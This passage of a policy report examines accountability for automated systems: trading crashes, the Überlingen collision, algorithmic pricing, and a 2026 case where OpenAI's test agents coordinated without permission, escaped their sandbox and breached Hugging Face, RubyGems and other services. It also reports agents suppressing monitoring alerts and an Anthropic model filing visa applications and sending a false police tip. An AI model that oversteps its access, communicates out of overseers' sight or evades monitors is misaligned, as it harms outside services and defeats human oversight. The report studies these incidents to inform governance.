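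The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. The price bands have a more mixed record. On 24 August 2015 they caused nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. The pauses made it hard for traders to work out what the funds were worth, which made the funds' prices less reliable. The exchanges later revised the procedure. People can set an automatic limit badly, and they may not find out until many limits take effect at once.

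The investigation had been slow partly because no single record showed orders from every firm and exchange. In 2012 the SEC therefore required the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. Whenever a broker receives, forwards, changes, cancels or completes an order, it reports the event and its precise time. The database links these reports, so a regulator can follow one order through several firms and back to the account that placed it. The two firms in the coffee example had no joined record of this kind.

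Brokers only began reporting to the database in 2020, ten years after the crash. It covers shares and options but not futures, so regulators could not use it alone to reconstruct another crash that began in the E-Mini market. The two regulators investigated the 2010 crash jointly, but the database still covers only the markets that one of them oversees.

### Knight Capital

The failure at Knight Capital, a large American broker, was just as fast, but it involved only one firm. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new system switched on by mistake. The function kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough.

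City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that Knight sent four million unintended orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. That is about 1,500 orders a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Other investors rescued it, and it later merged with a rival.

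The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident, the market access rule, in 2010. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that from 2011 the rule required brokers with direct access to an exchange to maintain controls on their risks. The broker's software must check each order before it reaches the exchange, and block any order that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

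According to Finance Magnates, the SEC found that Knight had not connected the account that received the unwanted shares to its automatic controls on the firm's overall exposure, and that it lacked a proper certification for 2012. Assuming the unwanted holdings grew steadily to $4.5 billion over the 45 minutes, a $100 million limit would have stopped the program after one minute.

Knight's staff also had a chance to intervene before the market opened, and speed does not explain why they missed it. Advisor.ca reports that an internal system had by then sent them 97 automated emails identifying an error, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so it is understandable that busy staff ignored them.

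Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay a $12 million penalty, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with Knight's trading loss, because the New York Stock Exchange had cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest and Knight had to honour the rest. Identifying the responsible party was easy because one registered firm owned the servers, the software and the account. The Flash Crash also took place within minutes, but no firm controlled the whole loop, which suggests that accountability depended more on the number of owners than on the speed of the machines.

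### The collision over Überlingen

In trading, people were mostly absent during the critical minutes. Over southern Germany in 2002, a person intervened and made the outcome worse.

Large aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates whether any of them is about to come too close. If two aircraft both have TCAS, their units coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then carry out the instructions.

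On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at the same height. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

- About 50 seconds before the collision, the units in both aircraft warned their crews of traffic.
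- At 43 seconds, the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend.
- At about 35 seconds, the two units agreed on a solution. The Boeing's crew heard "descend" and obeyed. The Tupolev's crew heard "climb" but had already begun to descend.
- At 29 seconds, the controller repeated the instruction to descend.
- At 8 seconds, the Tupolev's unit told its crew to climb faster. The aircraft continued down.

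All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. This was a reasonable reading of the airline's operations manual, which gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew.

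The controller was working alone at two screens, on separate radio frequencies, and was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards another airport. A colleague had gone to rest. Managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, had tolerated this night-time practice for years. The controller did not know that maintenance had turned off a visual warning of approaching aircraft. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone, but could not get through.

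On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even if a controller contradicted it, unless doing so was too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, amended its procedures accordingly. A controller who learns that a crew is following a TCAS instruction must no longer try to change the aircraft's path. The controller is also not responsible for separating the aircraft from the traffic concerned until the conflict is over, so the rule removes that responsibility during the seconds when the controller cannot usefully exercise it.

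TCAS is a good example of the limited authority that Raz's theory would allow a machine. It does one task, and the units on two aircraft can coordinate in a way that two crews and a controller cannot in half a minute. But people still certify the units, train pilots to use them and decide when pilots may disregard them. Engineers later improved the software so that it could reverse its instructions more reliably when one crew did not comply.

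German law barred the BFU from assigning blame, since its purpose was to prevent further accidents, so the courts dealt with blame separately. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed the controller in 2004. The controller was a clear candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone, but the prosecution also reached the people who had organised the night shift. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

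Responsibility between countries was less clear. The aircraft collided over Germany, but a letter of agreement had put Zurich in charge of that airspace. In 2006 a court in Konstanz held the German state liable to the Tupolev's operator because Germany had not validly transferred control of the airspace to a Swiss company. Germany appealed, and the parties settled before a final ruling.

Human institutions have also failed seriously. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS, and about 100 people were injured. ICAO had still not resolved which instructions crews should follow when another crew made the same choice over Überlingen 17 months later.

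### German petrol prices

Markets and airlines can at least recognise a crash. When software raises prices, customers may not know that anything has happened.

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, so drivers can compare prices, but rival stations can also monitor one another continuously. In 2017, pricing software that learns from such data became widely available. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

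The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. Two of them describe the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The team measured how often each station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to changes in oil prices and in the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted abruptly within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met the test, mostly from the summer of 2017 onwards.

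Stations that adopt software may differ from the others in ways that also affect their margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted whether each station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had done so, since a brand's headquarters may subsidise software for all its stations regardless of local conditions.

By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations with no nearby competitor saw no such increase, which suggests that the software affected competition and didn't just make each station more efficient. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. These stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which gives each station less reason to cut its price because doing so wins few extra customers.

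The German result fits the laboratory experiments in which pricing agents learned to collude, but the evidence is indirect. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands. In Sweden, where researchers could see which software each station used, the few stations that adopted AI had slightly lower margins on average. The German result is therefore good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but not that it always does.

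Competition law has trouble with this case because it generally prohibits agreements, and no one at the stations needed to agree on anything. A station that independently buys software and lets it react to public prices has probably broken no law. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could instead examine the pricing rules in the code. They could run the software in a simulated market before its release and flag it if it keeps prices high by punishing every price cut. This is possible because regulators can test the software's rules, whereas a manager's strategy may never be written down.

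Germany has since restricted how often petrol stations can raise prices, though in response to a fuel crisis and not to this study. The Bundeskartellamt (2026), the country's competition authority, saw a station change its prices up to 50 times in one day. Since 1 April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Fuel Prices And Competition Law*, stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. The legislation also requires refiners and wholesalers to justify suspiciously high prices, but it does not address the software at petrol stations.

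In July, *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026) reported far fewer price swings. Fewer swings did not bring cheaper fuel, however. Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) reported that economists found the margin on petrol was six cents a litre higher in the two weeks after the rule began than in the two weeks before. A station that cuts its price has to wait until the next noon to raise it again, which may discourage cuts. The comparison is short and comes from a turbulent period, but by September ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) also reported that the hoped-for lower prices had not arrived.

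Smaller stations increased their margins most. The economists suspect that large chains held back because they feared an investigation. If so, the prospect of having to answer for their prices later restrained some companies, even though no official approved those prices. The database also lets the authorities detect illegal increases. Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel* reports that it has recorded many departures from the rule for state officials to examine. A limit on when stations raise prices is therefore fairly easy to enforce, but deciding which prices are too high is much harder. No one has had to answer for the higher margins that Assad and colleagues found.

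### RealPage and the meaning of an agreement

RealPage sold many competing landlords software that recommended what rents to charge. The recommendations used private data that the company collected from landlords, including rents, renewals and vacancies. ProPublica investigated RealPage in 2022, and legal experts told its reporters that the arrangement could result in cartel-like behaviour. Renters began to sue the company, and the US government followed in August 2024.

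Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, requires an agreement. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) bases its central theory on each landlord's contract with RealPage. Under this theory, competing landlords in effect agreed to align their prices by sharing private data and agreeing to use the software as RealPage had designed it, even if they never met to fix rents. The department also alleged that some landlords had discussed pricing at RealPage's user meetings, and that the software contained "guardrails" that tended to push rents above the competitive level.

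RealPage settled in November 2025. As Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press, it paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. It accepted several restrictions on its software:

- It may not use competing landlords' private data when recommending a particular rent, with narrow exceptions.
- It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease.
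- It may not prevent landlords from rejecting a recommendation. Each landlord must set its own conditions for accepting recommendations automatically.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend this by up to 18 months.

These terms restrict the information the software can use and let the government check afterwards, without requiring an official to approve any rent. A July 2026 settlement with Willow Bridge, a company that manages more than 240,000 apartments, goes further in one respect. It lets the government inspect the code of Willow Bridge's own pricing software, according to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). This is close to what Clark and Ershov proposed.

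Renters received money through a separate case. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that a federal court gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to settlements in which 41 landlords and property managers will pay $359.9 million, again without admitting liability. About $222 million will remain after lawyers' fees and other deductions, but before administrative costs. The calculation assumes overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market, or $30 to $195 a month on a monthly rent of $1,500. Claims against RealPage itself continue.

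Critics can fairly call this a modest result. The law firm Taft thinks landlords can carry on mostly as usual, according to its article *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*. Because the parties settled, no court in these cases has decided whether using common software amounts to an agreement to align prices. In a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the hotels' separate contracts for pricing software did not unlawfully restrain trade. The claim before that court did not involve pooling confidential data. The shared data therefore gave the government a stronger case against RealPage than it would have had against unconnected programs that learned to keep prices high, as the German ones may have done.

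### Limits beforehand and judgement afterwards

In these cases people governed by writing limits in advance, letting machines apply some of them, and holding people or companies to account later. They rarely supervised each act.

| Case | Main limit or remedy | Who investigated or sued | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Trading pauses and price bands | The CFTC and SEC | Nobody for the crash as a whole |
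| Knight Capital | Checks on orders before they reach the exchange | The SEC | Knight, through its losses and a penalty |
| Überlingen | Priority for TCAS over controllers | The BFU and Swiss prosecutors | Four convicted Skyguide managers |
| German petrol | None for the software, but one price rise a day since 2026 | Academic economists | Nobody for the higher margins |
| RealPage | Restrictions on the use of competitors' data | Journalists, renters and the US government | Landlords, who are paying renters |

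People therefore cannot approve or correct each action of a system that acts faster than they do. They can still decide how much a broker may risk or which instruction a pilot should follow, and a court can still examine managers' decisions years later. The managers who tolerated a single controller at night had years to change the rota, and Knight could have connected its account to the controls long before the market opened.

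The method has two serious weaknesses. People often set a limit only after an accident has shown what it should be, which was too late for the passengers killed over Überlingen. The method also requires somebody to define the harm. A regulator can define it as a 5% fall in a share price, but German competition law had no comparable test for prices that rose without an agreement.

### How AI agents differ

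The three fields also have features that make this method easier to use, and coordinating AI agents may lack them.

Most of the important participants need a licence. Knight was a registered broker, and the SEC could have restricted its business. Airlines, pilots and controllers all need official approval, which a regulator can withdraw. By contrast, almost anyone can run an AI agent on the internet, and without the kind of identity system discussed in a later section, a regulator may not know whom to exclude.

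TCAS and trading programs also have fixed functions. TCAS can tell a crew to climb, descend or adjust its vertical speed, but it cannot change the flight plan. A trading program buys and sells, so a limit on money or price controls much of the damage it can do. An agent that can send messages, run code and assign work to other agents has many more ways to cause harm, and no single limit covers them all. Its provider may also update the model, so last month's test results may not apply to the agent running today.

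Pausing activity is also easier when it all passes through one venue. Every E-Mini trade passed through CME, so CME could pause them all. American shares trade on many exchanges, which needed a common plan before they could do the same. Agents that deal with one another across companies and countries may have no common point where anyone could pause them. Banks, payment networks and cloud companies could provide one for some activities, but an agent may be able to switch to another provider.

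Even where people can halt a system, stopping it may be dangerous. Investors can usually wait five minutes to trade a share, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it needs a safe manoeuvre to fall back on. Agents that supply essential goods also need a fallback. Designers would have to decide what each agent should do when its normal operation stops, and make sure that the fallback actions of different agents do not conflict.

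Finally, investigators could usually identify the brokers, airlines and landlords who owned the machines, even when they disagreed about fault. If an agent has no owner, an investigator could reconstruct every step it took and still have nobody to question.

These differences apply to some groups of agents more than others. In the insulin case, for example, the firms are known and the agents have narrow jobs. Speed is hardly a problem there either, because a person with the right information could easily have sent a van within nine days.

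## Who answered when an AI company's agents coordinated without permission in 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing coordinated without permission, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They entered outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No person had told them to do either.

The case tests accountability under favourable conditions, because OpenAI was both provider and operator. It built the agents, ran them and could stop them, so nobody has to divide responsibility among three firms, as in the insulin case, or search for a missing owner. OpenAI is obviously the actor in Bovens's terms, but it is much less clear which forum could make the company explain itself, judge the explanation and impose consequences.

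### Who noticed and who disclosed

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company detected and stopped the activity on its own. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

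OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced its role the next day.

OpenAI admitted to the incident only a day after discovering it, but its staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents going online when they should not have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided not to stop the tests. On 4 July the agents caused an outage, and the tests resumed after the security team repaired the damage.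 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the outage did not realise that the agents had a message board or how much their communication mattered. As in Thompson's account of government failures, the people in charge lacked information that others in the organisation had.

California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. KQED explains that the largest developers must notify the state within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, but only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Even a mandatory report would have gone to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not the public. OpenAI's announcement in July was therefore voluntary, and Bovens does not count volunteering information as accountability.

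### Four months without a suspect at RubyGems

RubyGems distributes packages of reusable code for the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that someone submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Security companies named the episode GemStuffer but could not explain its purpose.

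On 11 September three outside researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, published evidence, which they acknowledged was circumstantial, that the packages came from OpenAI's agents. For example, hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and the agents had sought 49 of the same files as the agents in another incident. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had been involved but described their tasks as benign. The tasks may have been benign, but that doesn't excuse much, since an agent can do harm while pursuing a harmless task, as in IMDA's hypothetical case where Alice's assistant hacked a company to book a class.

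Hugging Face knew whom to hold responsible within a week of announcing the breach, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, took his demands directly to OpenAI's executives. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked for the details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. RubyGems had nobody to make such demands of for four months, and it might have waited longer if three people had not investigated on their own initiative.

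Other disclosures were also late. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In June, its agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency, and OpenAI learned of the breach in August. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox.

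By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. OpenAI generally withholds their names where it thinks they need protection, though they are free to come forward. This is reasonable when a victim hasn't yet fixed a weakness, but it makes it hard for anyone else to judge how much harm the agents did.

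### An independent investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI asked two outside organisations to study the Hugging Face incident: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let their researchers talk to staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Forlini reports that the researchers identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The two organisations published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI alone to learn the scale of the incident. METR said the arrangement set "an excellent precedent".

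OpenAI limited the study to events between 7 and 13 July. The agents did most of their damage to Hugging Face in those days, so the period suited a study of why they misbehaved. But it excluded the sighting in late May, the decision on 27 June to continue, the outage on 4 July and the discovery on 19 July. Those events matter most for understanding what OpenAI's managers knew and why they let the tests go on, and the public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about them.

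METR had recommended much broader investigations in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour, which could take weeks or months. Senator Ed Markey and other critics object that AI companies have a financial and legal interest in the result and too much control over the inquiry. Johnson notes that the companies set the scope, terms and timing of such work.

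The critics are right about the structure, although nothing suggests that METR and Redwood softened their findings. OpenAI allowed the two organisations to do part of an accountability forum's job. They could question the company and publish a judgement, but they could not compel an answer, extend the period or impose a consequence.

### What OpenAI accepted and promised

OpenAI has been fairly candid about its failings. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded sooner to early signals. To measure what the models could do, it had tested them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It also had not used its system for monitoring the models' reasoning during these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

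In August the company set out several changes:

- It now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation.
- It is writing clearer rules about when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.
- After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
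- It paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards.

The rules about who can stop a test assign responsibility in the way Thompson recommends. If the 30-minute rule had existed on 27 June, and the alert had counted as severe, the staff on call would have needed a reason to let the tests continue. OpenAI also lost time to the pause, so these measures were more than symbolic. But the company can change its own rules, and monitoring can fail. In October it reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

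OpenAI also set up a procedure for publishing cases in which its models misbehave. It released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September with six reports. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains that researchers refer incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The company may publish before it finishes investigating, and it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. For now, OpenAI decides which cases the public hears about, as it did with the German wiki.

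### State attorneys general and a lawsuit

The officials who can compel answers started later. According to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of state attorneys general led by Iowa asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests until it could show that it controlled them. Alabama's Attorney General announced a subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the beginning of October, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

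California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

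OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is partly true. A METR report in May documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, and Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests. But OpenAI contributed information to METR's report, which covered agents that escaped from their test environments. The company would therefore find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen this type of harm two months later.

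The financial penalties may be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and an order to change the tests or surrender profits would matter more. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

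Civil penalties would also go to public funds, not to the services the agents entered. OpenAI has given Hugging Face access to its programme for cyber defenders, as OpenAI (2026) announced in July, but neither Hugging Face nor RubyGems appears to have received compensation.

Criminal liability is unlikely under present federal hacking law, because in many of the reported cases no human asked an agent to break into anything. The AI Agent Accountability Act would address this. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told a House committee on 2 December that such incidents "trace back to human decisions" (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). People designed the test environments, set the objectives and supervised the runs, and Chilson thinks existing law can require them to do so with reasonable care. The OpenAI case supports this view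 better than the insulin case, because at least one person considered stopping the tests on 27 June and decided not to. A court would still have to find that this decision, or the design of the tests, was careless.

### Congress looks for a remedy

Congress is also a forum, and it began asking questions publicly on 30 September, when a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Its chair, Josh Hawley, argued that AI developers should pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents and safeguards. He warned that agents now do too much work, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

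The White House had preferred a safety pledge that it called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the pledge because a company could decide it was no longer bound. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

At the House hearing in December, Democrats promised to investigate AI companies starting in January. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know first where existing laws fell short. He added that a regulation that takes two or three years to write may be out of date by the time it takes effect. This is a good objection to detailed technical rules but a weak one to a body that investigates incidents, because the power to demand records doesn't depend on how the latest model works.

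Lawmakers and the White House have proposed several arrangements for investigating or reporting incidents. None of the bills has become law.

| Proposal | Who would act | Main power or duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | An independent board with five members | Subpoenas and public reports | Senator Markey introduced it in September 2026 |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | A board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Reviews and recommendations | Representatives Luttrell and Torres introduced it on 18 November 2026 |
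| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Department | Developers must report within seven days | Representative Moran introduced it in June 2026 |
| White House reporting process | Federal officials | Developers report incidents to the government | Officials began designing it in October 2026 |

### Investigating without blame

Markey's board would address the main weakness of the METR and Redwood study, which was confined to a single week in July. The president would appoint the board's members and the Senate would confirm them, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and employ its own engineers and forensic experts, so no company could limit its investigations in that way. It would also study near misses, which people could report anonymously, according to ExecutiveGov.

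The board might not have taken up the Hugging Face case, however. Johnson describes its remit as attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov's slightly broader description also includes other systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. RubyGems would be a doubtful case under either description.

The ROOT CAUSE Act would put its board inside an existing agency. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that board members would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish their criteria for choosing cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board could neither regulate companies nor enforce the law, and its reviews would not decide who was liable in civil or criminal cases. Markey's bill also rules out findings of legal fault.

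Both bills follow the practice of air accident investigation. Under the international standard, the only purpose of an inquiry is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. In the United States, lawyers cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in a suit for damages, although they can use its factual findings. A mechanic who expects to lose his job or go to prison because of an investigator's report has good reason to say little. Investigators looking for a culprit may also stop when they find one. After the Überlingen collision, they might have stopped at the controller and left the conflicting procedures in place.

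AI companies face a similar dilemma. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Other developers could use that record to prevent another incident, but a plaintiff could also use it to win a case against the company. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, while OpenAI says it is engaging constructively. Whatever the reason for the disagreement, a company that may have to defend itself in court has an incentive to be careful about what it writes down.

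In aviation, investigators explain accidents and other institutions assign responsibility. Swiss courts convicted four managers after the Überlingen collision, and regulators can withdraw the licences of pilots and airlines. If Congress created an AI board but no other body assigned responsibility, the board might explain exactly what went wrong, but Hugging Face and RubyGems might still bear their own losses. The developer could also ignore the board's recommendations, because the board, like aviation investigators, could not enforce them.

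An investigation that assigns no blame can still help a later court. Once a board has publicly described a failure, the next company that fails in the same way will struggle to call it unforeseeable. This depends on how specific the findings are and whether Congress lets courts use them. Investigators can describe what a person did without deciding whether that person was negligent, which would avoid Thompson's objection to the 9/11 Commission. A useful report on the OpenAI case would establish who decided to continue on 27 June, what they had been told and whether they had the authority to stop.

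### Reporting to the federal government

A board can investigate only the incidents it learns about. In October the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Anthropic had just revealed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website after a practice version failed to load. Hoefer writes that the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a reporting process.

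The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and thereby compromises its operator's controls, even if this affects no one outside the company. By this definition, OpenAI might have had an incident or a near miss to report in late May, before its agents had touched Hugging Face. The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

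Representative Moran's bill would legally require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous activity, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight, to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Under such a law, if the team that saw the agents in late May had recognised what it was seeing, the department could have known in early June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

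A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not make the company discover it sooner. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and the police heard about it in early October, so a duty to report immediately would have shortened only the delay after Anthropic noticed. Both the White House process and Moran's bill direct reports to the government, so a service like RubyGems would still learn whose agents had entered its systems only if an official or the developer told it.

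## Institutions that could identify, insure and set rules for coordinating agents

RubyGems waited four months to learn whose agents had flooded it with packages, and it seems to have received no compensation. OpenAI changed its own rules after the incidents, but those rules don't bind other companies. An investigation board might explain what happened, but other institutions would have to connect agents to the people who run them, pay the victims and write rules that apply across companies. In late 2026 these institutions exist only in part, as draft laws, voluntary standards and insurance policies that don't mention agents.

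### Connecting an agent to its operator

Police can use a number plate to find a car's owner, while a witness can learn almost nothing from it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar arrangements for AI agents. Identity binding confirms who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent, while an agent ID is a unique label for one running copy of an agent. Each copy needs its own label because an operator may run thousands of copies with different instructions. Nobody could reliably tell them apart by watching them, since the same prompt can lead to different actions each time, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out.

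A registry would hold these links. An operator would submit proof of its identity along with a public key, a published code that lets anyone check the operator's digital signatures. If the registry accepted the proof, it would issue a credential, which it would withdraw if the operator broke the rules. Before dealing with an agent, the other party's software would check the agent's signature against the registry, much as browsers already verify websites. Arbel and colleagues, who propose a national registry for their algorithmic corporations, expect this check to take milliseconds.

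*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) would put the registry on a blockchain so that nobody could quietly change an entry. Someone would still have to vouch for the entries, and the paper gives that job to auditors and the companies that sell models. Certifiers can be careless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

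A registry would probably not have identified the agents at RubyGems. OpenAI had not meant them to reach outside systems, so it would have had no reason to give them credentials for doing so. A registry would have helped only if RubyGems had rejected everyone without a credential, which would be difficult for a service that also accepts packages from people and ordinary programs. Chan and colleagues expect many services to face this difficulty.

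### Proving what an agent may do

An agent also has to show what its operator has allowed it to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that are limited in scope, expire, and do not work if the agent gives them to someone else.

Suppose the pharmacy chain in the insulin case gives its ordering agent a credential to spend up to €50,000 a week. The agent cannot transfer this credential, but the chain may let it issue a narrower one that allows a second agent to buy €5,000 of insulin today. When the second agent places an order, the wholesaler's software follows the signatures back to the first agent and then to the pharmacy chain. If a signature is missing or the order exceeds a limit, the software rejects the order. Such credentials would solve much of the broken authorisation problem that Srinivasan describes.

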